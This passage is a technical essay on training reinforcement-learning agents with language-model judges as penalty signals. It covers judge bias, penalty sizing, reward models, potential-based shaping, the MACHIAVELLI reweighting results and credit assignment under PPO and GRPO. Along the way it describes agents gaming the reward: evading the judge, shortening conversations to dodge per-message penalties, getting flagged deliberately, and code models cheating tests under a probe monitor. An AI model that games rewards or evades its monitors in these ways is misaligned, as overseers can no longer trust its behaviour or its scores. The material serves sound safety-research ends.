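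A common remedy for order bias, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, is to ask in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of queries. Putting each pair in random order needs only one query per pair and may be enough for training. Yu proves that order bias adds noise but leaves the average update unchanged, provided the order is unrelated to what the agent did. Always listing the newer episode first would break that condition. In LunarLander, simulated order bias that reversed about a quarter of the labels reduced the final score only from 262 to 250.

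One can test the wording by writing several prompts with the same meaning, including one in which the opposite answer signals the offence, and running them all on the same labelled episodes. The best prompt then needs to be tested on a fresh sample, because the highest of several scores will be partly due to luck.

Repeating a prompt unchanged shows how much of the judge's error is random. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* notes that Haldar and Hockenmaier found materially different scores from one run to the next. If a judge is wrong 10% of the time at random, the majority of three answers is wrong 2.8% of the time. Repetition doesn't correct a consistent error, such as always mistaking blood for a spill.

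### The lander that had to finish on the left

Yu also trained agents on a judge's verdicts, and the experiment shows how a judge can pass a sensible test and still fail in training. The task was LunarLeft, a version of LunarLander in which the craft must finish on the left half of the pad. The game's own reward doesn't depend on the side. The judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, received the goal and the extra requirement in plain language. The agent made groups of eight attempts from the same starting position. Every 20 steps, the judge ranked descriptions of what happened from then on in each attempt still running, and training made the actions that led to the higher-ranked continuations more likely. There was no task reward, so the agent had to learn both how to land and which side to land on from the judge's rankings.

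Before training, Yu gave the judge pairs of landings, one on the left and one on the right. The judge picked the left one in 98% of the pairs. Yu then started five training runs, and the craft crashed in every episode of all five.

An untrained lander almost always crashes, so nearly every early comparison was between two crashes, but the test had included no comparisons of that kind. The descriptions also left out the craft's speed and whether its legs had touched the ground, so the judge could not tell a near-landing from a high-speed impact.

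Yu added the missing details and reran the experiment. The judge's accuracy rose from 74% to 78% when one crash was clearly better than the other by the true objective, but stayed at 53%, close to chance, when the two crashes were almost equally bad. The table gives the results over the last ten updates of each run. "Correct comparisons" are labels computed from the true objective, which subtracts 80 points for finishing on the right without crashing.

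| Training signal | Runs | Landed | Crashed | Finished on the left, among episodes without a crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game's own reward (PPO) | 10 | 81% | 5% | 52% |
| True objective as a reward (PPO) | 10 | 71% | 5% | 67% |
| Correct comparisons at every step | 10 | 96% | 2% | 74% |
| Correct comparisons every 20 steps | 10 | 92% | 2% | 80% |
| Language model, original descriptions | 5 | 0% | 100% | – |
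| Language model, improved descriptions | 5 | 27% | 30% | 99% |

With the improved descriptions, all five runs learned the requirement, and between 97% and 100% of episodes without a crash ended on the left. Many of these were not landings, because 43% of all episodes ran out of time. The landing rate also varied between runs, with a 95% interval of 32 percentage points either side of the average. Yu had predicted a landing rate of at least 85%, and had planned to add more runs only if it reached 80%.

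During this training the judge agreed with the correct labels in only 60% to 69% of comparisons. The run with correct comparisons every 20 steps used the same method and landed 92% of the time, so the poor landing rate is very probably due to the labels. Yu attributes it to the nearly equal crashes that dominate early training. It's harder to explain why four more points of accuracy on the clearer crashes should raise the landing rate from zero to 27%. Perhaps the judge's original errors kept favouring the same kind of crash, which would do more harm than the same number of scattered mistakes.

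This failure is less likely when the penalty is added to a task reward, because the agent still learns to land from the task reward. The penalty can still fail when the agent's behaviour changes. Klissarov and colleagues saw performance collapse in NetHack when they collected all the judge's preferences before training, probably because the agent soon behaved in ways that the early episodes didn't cover.

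### Choosing the test episodes

The designer has to test the judge on behaviour from both early and late in training. For the early part, a short pilot run on the task reward alone is usually enough. The designer saves the agent at the start, after a tenth of the run, halfway and at the end, and collects 500 episodes from each copy. From each set, people might label 40 episodes that the judge flagged and 80 that it passed, for a total of 480 labels. The designer then needs to calculate the miss and false-alarm rates separately for each copy, using the weighting described above.

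A judge that compares pairs should be tested on pairs formed exactly as they will be in training. Suppose 95% of early pairs compare one crash with another, and the judge gets 55% of those right and 98% of the rest. Its accuracy at that stage is about 57%, but a designer who had tested it only on pairs that include a landing would expect 98%.

A pilot without the penalty can't show how the agent will behave once it starts avoiding the penalty. Whittingham's robot, for instance, began keeping away from the cat. People can write some likely evasions by hand, such as a support agent ending conversations early instead of belittling customers. A language model can also help find them. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) had one analyse an agent's policy during training and identify situations where the agent might fail, then ran the agent in those situations.

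The remaining cases have to come from the real training run. Labelling 50 new episodes after each tenth of training requires another 500 labels. If the judge flags fewer and fewer episodes, most of the new labels should go to episodes it passed, because the decline could mean either that the agent has improved or that the judge no longer detects the unwanted behaviour.

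## Turning a judgement into a penalty of the right kind and size

The language model's judgement has to be converted into a number before the learning algorithm can use it. This conversion matters as much as the judgement, because a poor conversion can produce an agent that keeps misbehaving or does nothing at all, even when the judgement is accurate.

Most of the calculations below use one example from Whittingham's cat game. Suppose the robot can reach the fruit in 11 steps by driving over the cat, which earns 0.901, or in 17 steps by taking a detour, which earns 0.847. The routes are invented, but the rewards follow from the game's formula. Suppose also that the judge catches 97% of deaths and flags 0.3% of harmless episodes, as GPT-4o-mini did.

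### Formulas and their incentives

The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount, p, from every episode that the judge flags:

reward = task reward − p × V

V is 1 for a flagged episode and 0 for any other. The penalty is the same size however much reward the episode received, and the total reward can fall below zero. Designers can add several such penalties together. Baldo and colleagues subtracted 0.5 for each bad habit in a counsellor's reply, so a reply with three habits lost 1.5, and the total penalty grew with the number of habits even though each verdict was only yes or no. They also dropped some penalties during training and reintroduced some later. Once a penalty is dropped, a habit that the original reward favours can return.

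A penalty can instead depend on how confident the judge is:

reward = task reward − λ × ψ

Here ψ is the estimated probability that the target behaviour occurred, and λ is the penalty at full certainty. *hacktrace* (2026) applies this formula to language models that learn to write code and may cheat on the tests, with λ set at 2 or 10. Its ψ comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, but a judge's probability for the answer "yes" could serve the same purpose. (The training uses GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group, so these values of λ aren't directly comparable with the penalties below.)

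This formula gives a smaller penalty for a doubtful verdict than for a confident one, but it also penalises harmless episodes. If ψ averages 0.05 on honest solutions, a λ of 10 gives them an average penalty of 0.5. *hacktrace* therefore separately reports the penalty on honest solutions late in training, and how many of them the probe rated at 0.5 or more. The agent can also increase its reward by reducing ψ from 0.05 to 0.01, so training continues to change behaviour that was already harmless. A yes-or-no penalty no longer has this effect once an episode is safely below the judge's threshold.

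Whittingham's rule set the reward of a flagged episode to zero:

reward = task reward × (1 − V)

Setting a flagged episode's total reward to zero leaves no penalty size to choose. With the illustrative judge, the safe choice earns more on average if its task reward is more than about 3% of the harmful choice's. A robot that can only wait therefore needs some reward for waiting, as Whittingham's robot had. The rule also fails badly where task rewards can be negative. If a slow episode totals −20, setting it to zero raises the reward by 20, so the agent learns to get itself flagged.

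The remaining option is to mix in a score at every step:

reward = task reward + w × score

The weight w sets how much the score counts. Nazir and Banerjee (2025), in *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL*, added feedback to the task reward in this way for a simulated car on a motorway. To imitate human feedback, they wrote rules for different driving styles. A balanced rule set gave +1 for making no lane changes and −1 for two or three, while an aggressive one gave −2 for none and +2 for two or three. Biased feedback of this kind cut the average episode reward by nearly 94% compared with unbiased feedback, while feedback from a language model did about as well as the unbiased rules. The added term was large enough to outweigh the task reward, so the agent's performance depended on the feedback being right.

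Scoring every step also gives the agent an incentive to lengthen or shorten episodes. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes, and that even a bonus given only once can change which of two episodes earns more. Repeated penalties have the opposite effect. If a support agent loses an average of 0.05 per message because the judge is never quite certain, it can avoid losing 0.5 by ending the conversation ten messages early. The designer can cause this by accident when choosing a scale. Moving the scores from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 0 keeps the ranking of messages the same but rewards short conversations instead of long ones.

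### Learning a penalty from comparisons

A judge that only compares episodes gives no number to subtract. The usual solution is to train a reward model whose scores account for the judge's choices. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, and Lin (2025), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, both use the standard logistic formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

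P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the network's scores for A and B. If the scores are equal, the formula gives a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. For each pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the judge's choice. Training reduces this loss by raising the scores of preferred items and lowering those of rejected items.

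The formula contains only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change any probability. The scores therefore have no natural zero and don't show where acceptable behaviour ends. To set a penalty, the designer has to find a cut-off k from hand-labelled episodes. The designer could then subtract w × (k − r) from the reward of any episode whose score r is below k, where the weight w sets how steeply the penalty grows.

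The differences also measure how consistently the judge prefers one item, not how much worse the other one is. Lin shows this by sending the same comparison to a language model several times. If the model prefers A in nine of ten answers, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. If it prefers each item five times, the best-fitting difference is 0. If it always prefers A, a larger difference always fits better, so only the limits of the network or the training stop the difference growing. A judge will probably always prefer a clean episode to one with a broken vase, and always prefer the broken vase to an episode in which a person dies. The reward model can learn that order correctly and still score the death only slightly below the broken vase.

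### When to replace the judge with a reward model

The main reason to use a reward model is to reduce the number of calls to the language model. Zhong and colleagues considered asking a large language model about every step during training, but rejected this as too slow and expensive. Instead, they collected its yes-or-no answers in batches and used them to train a small model, which then chose the actions for their agent to imitate. In one of Lin's grid games, where the agent had to unlock two doors, 6,000 labelled pairs were enough to train a reward model. The agent then trained for up to about 700,000 steps, so one call per step would have required more than a hundred times as many answers.

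A reward model can also be more accurate than the answers it learned from, because random errors on similar situations partly cancel. Lin compared four language models on three grid games. In the game with one locked door, Llama 3 70B ranked 89% of pairs correctly, and the reward model trained on its rankings ranked 97% correctly. Mixtral, a weaker model, ranked 65% correctly, and its reward model ranked 74% correctly. The reward model was at least as accurate as the language model in all twelve combinations.

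Consistent errors don't cancel out, which is one reason Nazir and Banerjee avoided a learned model. Such a model can also become outdated when the agent's behaviour changes, so Müller and Kudenko requested new labels throughout training. Batches of five labels gave the worst results on all four tasks where they varied the batch size, but results for batches of 10, 20 and 40 differed little.

Direct calls are more practical when each episode already takes a lot of computation, as it does when the agent is a large language model. This is why Baldo and colleagues' smaller judge could check every reply. A robot simulator that produces a thousand steps per second leaves no time for such calls.

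### How large the penalty has to be

A fixed penalty has to make the harmful route worth less than the best safe alternative. In the illustrative game, the robot earns an average of 0.901 − 0.97p for driving over the cat and 0.847 − 0.003p for the detour. The detour is better if

p > (0.901 − 0.847) / (0.97 − 0.003) = 0.054 / 0.967 ≈ 0.056

The penalty must exceed the extra task reward the agent gains from the offence, divided by the difference between the judge's catch rate and its false-alarm rate. If the judge flags harmless and harmful episodes equally often, this difference is zero and no penalty is large enough.

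If the robot has no detour and can only give up the task, it loses the whole 0.901. The penalty then has to exceed 0.901 / 0.967, or about 0.93, which is nearly 17 times as large as with a detour, although the offence and the judge are the same. The agent will usually meet both situations. A designer who can't list the alternatives can use the full range of the task return. No episode in the cat game earns more than 1 or less than 0, so any penalty above 1 / 0.967, or about 1.03, covers every case.

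Discounting raises these figures. With the robot's discount of 0.99 per step and a penalty that arrives at the end of the episode, the break-even point for the detour rises from 0.056 to about 0.107. Long delays matter much more. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a bound for an agent that, after a violation, stays in the unsafe state for ever and loses C at every step:

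C > (highest reward − lowest reward) / γ^H − highest reward

The rewards are per step, γ is the discount factor, and H is the longest possible delay between the action that makes a violation unavoidable and the violation. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 for a delay of 10 steps and 1.73 for a delay of 100.

A huge penalty may make these calculations unnecessary if it falls only on real failures. For that case, *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under its conditions, some finite penalty always enforces a safety constraint and larger ones do not harm the optimal behaviour. A judge's false alarms add an upper limit, because they penalise the detour too. If the judge never flags a robot that stands still, as the table assumes throughout, standing still becomes better than the detour once the penalty exceeds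 0.847 divided by the false-alarm rate.

| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Smallest penalty that favours the detour over the offence | Smallest penalty that favours giving up over the offence | Penalty above which giving up beats the detour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97% | 0.3% | 0.056 | 0.93 | 282 |
| 97% | 5% | 0.059 | 0.93 | 17 |
| 97% | 18% | 0.068 | 0.93 | 4.7 |
| 65% | 0.4% | 0.084 | 1.4 | 212 |
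| 60% | 40% | 0.27 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The 18% in the third row comes from the earlier example of a judge that wrongly flags 1% of single steps. With that judge, a penalty of 5 would make standing still the best policy, even though a safe route to the fruit exists.

With an accurate judge, the upper limit on the penalty is so high that it hardly matters, but an oversized penalty can still harm learning. Whittingham's first policy earned a task reward of about 0.90 per episode, and the judge flagged 61% of its episodes. Under a penalty of 10, an average attempt would be worth about −5.2, while standing still would be worth 0. Learning would then strongly favour any episode in which the robot happened to stall until time ran out. The detour would be worth more, about 0.82, but the robot has to find it before it learns to stand still. For this policy, an average attempt is worth more than standing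 still only if the penalty is below about 1.48. A penalty between 1.03 and 1.48 would satisfy both requirements at the start of retraining. A designer who needs a larger penalty could raise it gradually as the agent learns to avoid the offence.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Designers often want a judge's opinion to speed up learning without letting its mistakes change the result. Potential-based shaping does this. It assigns a number, called the potential and written Φ(s), to every situation s. When an action takes the agent from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

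F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is again the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that adding this term leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever the potential is.

The proof for an episode that ends is short. Suppose the agent passes through four situations, s0 to s3. The discounted sum of its extra rewards is

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)]

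The terms γΦ(s1) and γ²Φ(s2) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave γ³Φ(s3) − Φ(s0). After N steps, the sum is γ^N Φ(sN) − Φ(s0). Φ(s0) is fixed before the agent acts. If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the first term is zero. Every episode from the same starting point then gains the same amount, −Φ(s0), so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

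Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the 1999 paper, illustrates the effect with a bicycle that loses 1 at every step and earns 100 at its goal. If the designer adds 3 for each step forward, going forward and then back yields 2 − 1 = 1, and the cyclist can repeat this forever. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had a similar problem when their simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, because they rewarded progress and didn't punish moving away. A potential that rises by 3 with each position adds 3 on the way forward and subtracts 3 on the way back, so the same loop yields 2 − 4 = −2.

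The condition about endings is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, entering the first yields 1,000γ and entering the second yields 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the ending with no task reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. Setting both potentials to zero solves the problem. A time limit also ends an episode, so the agent's situation when time runs out needs a potential of zero too.

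### Why shaping cannot save the cat

Suppose a designer gives every situation in which the cat is dead a potential of −1 and every other situation a potential of 0. Without discounting, the robot loses 1 when the cat dies and nothing more while the potential stays at −1. When the robot reaches the fruit, the episode ends and the potential returns to 0, so the robot gets the 1 back. The harmful route is still worth 0.901 and the detour 0.847, so the best policy still kills the cat.

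Discounting doesn't prevent this refund. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a death at step 5, the robot loses 0.99 at that step, gains 0.01 at each of steps 6 to 10, and gains 1 at step 11. Discounted to the start of the episode, these amounts sum to zero. Grześ explains more generally that a potential that declines during an episode produces negative rewards, and that a final potential of zero cancels them.

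If the designer keeps the potential at −1 when the episode ends, the robot never gets its 1 back, so the potential acts as a fixed penalty of 1 for a dead cat, well above the break-even figure of 0.056. Grześ removes this final term to protect the best policy, but keeping it could correct that policy here. The abstract of the 1999 paper states that the potential form is also necessary, in that any other added reward may lead to worse policies unless one knows more about the environment. A corrective penalty therefore can't come with the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

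The two methods work well together. Shaping with a potential based on progress can help the robot discover the detour, and a separate fixed penalty makes the detour worth taking. The shaping adds the same constant to both routes, so it doesn't change the break-even penalty. It would also make the robot less likely to learn to stand still before it has found a safe route.

### Language model scores as potentials

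Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, base the potential on a language model's estimate of progress. They prompt the model with the current subgoal, such as picking up a key, and a description of the situation. The model outputs a score from 0 to 1 for how close the agent is to completing the subgoal, and the potential is this score multiplied by a constant. They argue that the scores can be arbitrarily wrong in any situation without changing the best policies. Wrong scores can still slow learning.

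However, their formula scores the situations before and after each action against the same subgoal, even when the action completes that subgoal. When the robot picks up the key, its score rises to 1. The next step starts from its score on the new subgoal, perhaps 0 for opening the door, and the formula never counts the drop from 1 to 0. The changes in score no longer cancel out, so the agent keeps a bonus for every subgoal it completes. If the language model proposes a useless subgoal that is easy to complete, that bonus could change the best policy. Scoring the situation after the action against the new subgoal would restore the cancellation.

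Hounwanou and colleagues ran their numerical check on a problem with three situations, two actions and no changing subgoals. They compared all four fixed policies under four potentials, one of them 10 to 20 times as large as the task reward, and the same policy was best each time. In one test, the potential was 1 everywhere, including at the end, and the best return fell from 0.9 to 0.71. With a final potential of zero, it would have been −0.1. Failing to set the final potential to zero did not change the best policy in this small problem, but the same omission produces the wrong choice in Grześ's example.

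They also trained agents on a game where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, but they left out the shaping because calling a language model twice per step on an ordinary processor would have made training take weeks. The experiment therefore provides no evidence on whether the scores help an agent learn. *HarnessMDP* (2026) states the theorem for software that steers a language model agent through a fixed number of steps, and correctly requires the final potential to be zero. Its experiments also omit shaping, since they set every potential to zero.

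Müller and Kudenko did train with it. They had small vision-language models compare pairs of images from simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer or a microwave, and fitted a reward model to the comparisons with the logistic formula. They mapped its scores to the range from 0 to 0.9, set the potential to zero at the end of each episode, and used the result for shaping. The task reward was 1 for every step with the object in its goal position and 0 otherwise.

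The labels were poor, with accuracy ranging from 48% to 75% across seven tasks. On two of the tasks, the model did no better than always picking the same position. Shaping still did better than the task reward alone on all seven, though only slightly on those two. Adding a learned score directly to the task reward helped about as much as shaping on two of the five tasks with better labels, but interfered with learning on the other three. This fits the theory well, since adding the score directly, unlike shaping, could make a wrong policy the best one. Each result is an average of five runs.

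In a further test on opening a door, Müller and Kudenko replaced the language model with labels of known accuracy and trained 20 agents at each level. Agents learned the task even when every label was wrong, and they ended up doing better than agents with no shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the wrong labels may still have made the agents explore more. If so, some of the benefit in the main experiment may also have come from extra exploration rather than from the language model's knowledge.

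Lin's method looks similar but lacks the guarantee. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, which develops *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (2024), replaces the task reward at each step with the new situation's score minus the previous one's. Because the new score isn't discounted, these differences add up to the final score minus the first, so the agent learns to end in whatever situation the reward model rates most highly.

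Uncertain judgements have little effect when the reward is the difference between scores. If the language model gives conflicting answers about two situations, their scores become almost equal, and the agent gets almost no reward for moving between them. In a test with artificial labels that were only 60% accurate, agents learned nothing from one answer per pair but came close to the best possible return with ten. Those errors were random, however. In a task where a one-legged robot has to hop forward, the prompt asked which situation showed the faster robot. Lin believes this led the weaker language models to reward speed for its own sake. Their rewards worked worse as differences than as plain scores.

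### Reweighting actions while the agent runs

A designer can also leave the training alone and change the probabilities of the agent's actions when it is in use. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tested this on ten games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text games in which people have labelled choices for harms such as deception, theft and killing. They trained a separate agent on each game to score points. Small classifiers, trained on other games in the collection, then estimated which of the available actions involved a given harm. The final probability of each action was

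π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a)

P_agent comes from the trained agent, and P_classifier is high for actions that look harmless. The weight α ranges from 0, where only P_agent determines the choice of action, to 1, where only P_classifier does.

The comparison included agents from earlier work that were penalised during training. Whenever a classifier's harm score for an action passed a threshold, the training subtracted a fixed amount from that action's estimated value. The table gives points as a percentage of those available and scales the other two columns so that an agent acting at random scores 100.

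| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Trained for points with a harm penalty | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Reweighted, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Reweighted, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |

Mujtaba and colleagues emphasise that reweighting produced the fewest violations, but it also lost far more of the agent's points. The training penalty reduced violations by 56 and kept 93% of the points, while reweighting with α = 0.5 reduced them by 62 and kept 53%. With α = 1, the agent scored no better than random play, which is unsurprising, since the part of it that had learned the game no longer had any influence.

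Each reweighted agent was meant to avoid only one harm, but the table averages their total violations. Reweighting looks better when each agent is scored on the harm it was meant to avoid. At α = 1, the agent meant to avoid killing had a killing score of 50, compared with 102 for the agent with the training penalty. The corresponding deception scores were 65 and 98. At α = 0.5, the reweighted agents scored 79 for deception and 101 for killing, and the killing score was about the same as for random play.

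With this formula, a moderate α can only partly suppress a harmful action. If the trained agent chooses the action with a probability of 90%, then at α = 0.5 that probability can't fall below 45%, even if the classifier is certain. A penalty during training can reduce it almost to zero. When a harm is rare, reweighting could also steer the agent away from many useful, harmless actions. The classifiers were 89% accurate on average, but the data for killing contained around 100 positive examples and nearly 20,000 negative ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 11% of the negatives would raise about 2,200 false alarms.

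Operators can change α, or the harm to avoid, at any time without retraining the agent, though they have to run the classifier at every decision. They can also steer the agent towards harm. When Mujtaba and colleagues did this to the penalised agents, deception and killing rose close to the levels of agents trained only for points. Steering the same agents away from harm reduced many violations further, though by less than it did for agents trained without the penalty.

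## How the learning algorithm spreads a penalty over earlier actions

A judge that reads whole episodes gives its verdict after the last action, but the learning algorithm has to adjust the probability of each action separately. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as episodes get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes software-writing agents that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If such an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3, the simplest methods penalise dozens of correct later actions just as much.

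Suppose a support agent sends five messages per episode, and in 40% of episodes the third message belittles the customer. The judge detects this every time, and the agent receives a penalty of 1 at the end of the episode. The task reward is the same in every episode, so we can leave it out, and the average return is −0.4.

### Giving every action the whole return

The simplest method subtracts a fixed baseline, here the average return, from the return of the episode:

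advantage = return − baseline = −1 − (−0.4) = −0.6

The penalty comes after all five messages, so all five receive −0.6. In a clean episode, all five receive 0 − (−0.4) = +0.4.

A single episode doesn't show which message was at fault, but the average over many episodes does. A polite greeting that opens every conversation receives −0.6 in 40% of episodes and +0.4 in the other 60%, which averages to zero. The belittling message receives −0.6 every time the agent sends it, and a polite message in the same place always receives +0.4, so the agent gradually learns to send the polite one.

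Averaging also identifies earlier actions that make the unwanted behaviour more likely. Suppose the agent's second message asks the customer to explain again in half of episodes and offers a fix in the other half. The agent goes on to belittle the customer in 70% of episodes after asking again and 10% after offering a fix. Asking again then averages −0.3 and offering a fix averages +0.3, so the agent learns to avoid the situation where it tends to offend. However, averaging can't distinguish between two actions that always occur together. If the agent sends a particular harmless message before every insult and at no other time, that message also receives −0.6 every time.

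An apology in the fourth message has a similar problem, because it occurs only after an insult and always receives −0.6. But anything else the agent could have written at that point would also have received −0.6, and lowering every option equally leaves their probabilities unchanged. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves more generally that a baseline can depend on anything that happened before an action without distorting the average update.

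The algorithm needs many episodes to average out these errors. The greeting's advantage averages zero but has a standard deviation of 0.49, so it takes about 67 episodes to bring the uncertainty in its average down to a tenth of the offending message's −0.6. The problem is worse when offences are rare. If the agent offends in 1% of episodes, the baseline is −0.01, and a harmless message in an offending episode receives −0.99. It then takes 99 clean episodes with the same message, at +0.01 each, to cancel that one adjustment. If the agent tries an unusual message only once, in an offending episode, no later episodes cancel the penalty.

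Long episodes add to the noise because every action's adjustment changes the same network. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a yes-or-no reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than with one turn. This ratio refers to variance, so the same precision requires about 100 times as many episodes. The survey also cites agents trained on one reward per episode that failed to learn effective multi-turn behaviour or ended up repeating themselves.

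Discounting helps only when the penalty arrives soon after the offence. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step and a penalty of −1 at the end, the returns from the five messages are −0.66, −0.73, −0.81, −0.90 and −1, so the harmless last message is penalised most. If the penalty arrived immediately after the third message, the returns would be −0.81, −0.90, −1, 0 and 0, which is much closer to what the designer wants.

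Discounting also weakens late penalties, so the break-even penalty calculated earlier rises with the delay. Schulman and colleagues note that a discount factor γ roughly cuts off effects that arrive much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps later. This expression equals 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

### How a critic moves the blame

A critic replaces the fixed baseline with a prediction that changes during the episode. Suppose it has learned to predict a return of −0.4 until the third message and −1 once the agent has belittled the customer. The algorithm can then compute a one-step error for each action:

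error = reward + γ × (prediction after the action) − (prediction before it)

Without discounting (γ = 1), the five errors are:

- messages 1 and 2: 0 + (−0.4) − (−0.4) = 0
- message 3: 0 + (−1) − (−0.4) = −0.6
- message 4: 0 + (−1) − (−1) = 0
- message 5: −1 + 0 − (−1) = 0

The only negative error is at the third message, two steps before the penalty arrives. The error at the last message is zero because the critic had already predicted the penalty. The critic's predictions after the first affect how the errors are distributed across the actions, but the errors always add up to the return minus the first prediction, which is −0.6 here.

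Schulman and colleagues note that the one-step error has the same form as potential-based shaping, with the critic's prediction as the potential. In Whittingham's example, shaping alone couldn't save the cat because the agent recovered the lost reward at the end of the episode. Here the penalty is already part of the reward, and the critic only moves its effect to an earlier step.

The weakness of one-step errors is that they depend entirely on the critic being right. Generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman and colleagues introduced and PPO normally uses, blends them with the whole return:

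advantage at step t = error(t) + γλ × error(t+1) + (γλ)² × error(t+2) + …

The number λ is between 0 and 1. At 0, only the action's own error counts, while at 1 the sum equals the return from that action onwards minus the critic's prediction. Values in between give an action a share of later errors that shrinks with distance. With the common defaults of 0.99 for γ and 0.95 for λ, an action ten steps before the offence receives 54% of the offence's error.

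This table shows what each message receives in an offending episode, without discounting:

| Method | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 (the offence) | Message 4 | Message 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole return, fixed baseline | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Critic's input shows the offence, λ = 1 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Critic's input shows the offence, λ = 0.95 | −0.54 | −0.57 | −0.60 | 0 | 0 |
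| Critic's input shows the offence, λ = 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Critic's input hides the offence, λ = 0.95 | −0.49 | −0.51 | −0.54 | −0.57 | −0.60 |
| Critic's input hides the offence, λ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 |

### When the critic's input hides the offence

The last two rows of the table describe a critic that can't distinguish offending episodes from clean ones, so it predicts −0.4 throughout. The penalty at the end of an offending episode is then worse than the critic predicted, and the last message receives the largest share of it.

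With λ at 0, the agent never learns to stop sending the offending message, however long it trains. That message receives no penalty, while the last message receives −0.6 in offending episodes and +0.4 in clean ones, which averages to zero. Schulman and colleagues consider this kind of error (bias) more harmful than noise because more data reduces noise but doesn't correct a bias. With λ at 0.95, the offending message still receives −0.54 every time, so averaging can still detect the penalty, using about as much data as with no critic.

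The critic's input can easily leave out the offence, as with Whittingham's robot, whose map had a layer for the cat but none for the blood stain. If the program removes a dead cat from the map, the critic can learn that an empty cat layer means a penalty is coming. If the program leaves the cat marked, the map looks normal again as soon as the robot moves on. With this second kind of map, the critic in the five-step example would predict −1 just after the offence and then return to −0.4. The one-step errors would be 0, 0, −0.6, +0.6 and −0.6. The offence is correctly penalised, but moving away from it earns a bonus, and the last action is penalised even though it did nothing wrong.

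When the agent is a language model, the critic's input is the prompt and everything the agent has written, which includes any insult but may not show what a tool call did. If the agent deletes the wrong customer's record and the tool replies "OK", nothing in the text distinguishes this from a correct deletion.

Zhang proves that missing information can leave even the sign of the credit undetermined. In a version of the proof's example, a customer's account has a hidden flag in half of all cases. The agent gives a refund exactly when the flag is set, and every episode ends well. Two possibilities would produce exactly these records. In the first, refunds always end well but refusing one to a flagged customer would have ended badly, so refunding is better than refusing by half a point on average. In the second, refusals always end well but refunding an unflagged customer would have ended badly,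 so refunding is worse by half a point on average. A critic or judge that reads only the records can't tell which possibility is true.

This result occurs only if the agent acted on something the record leaves out. If the agent sometimes refunds and sometimes refuses regardless of the flag, both kinds of outcome will appear and averaging will work. The danger is greatest when the agent receives much more information than the critic or judge, for example when the agent receives a full screenshot and the critic or judge reads only a short text log.

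A critic can safely have more information than the agent, because it runs only during training and Schulman and colleagues' condition for a baseline doesn't require the agent to have the same information. A designer could give the critic an input that records whether the cat is alive without changing the inputs the robot receives when it is in use.

The critic also needs time to learn about a new penalty. An agent that continues from a checkpoint usually keeps its old critic, which predicts only the old rewards. In the support example, it would predict no penalty. With λ at 0.95, the five messages in an offending episode would receive −0.81, −0.86, −0.90, −0.95 and −1 until the critic learned to recognise the offence.

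### GRPO gives a whole response one number

A critic for a language model is usually another model of similar size. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, drops the critic because it takes substantial memory and computation, and because a reward on only the last token makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. Yang and colleagues add that developers can easily sample many responses to the same prompt, so a group average can replace the critic. They also note that critics still seem to help on very long reasoning tasks.

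GRPO compares the attempts in a group:

advantage of attempt i = (reward of attempt i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the agent makes four attempts at a support task, and three succeed, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.43, and the advantages are +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73. Now suppose the first attempt solved the customer's problem but belittled them, and the agent loses 1 for it. The rewards become 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages become −1, +1, +1 and −1.

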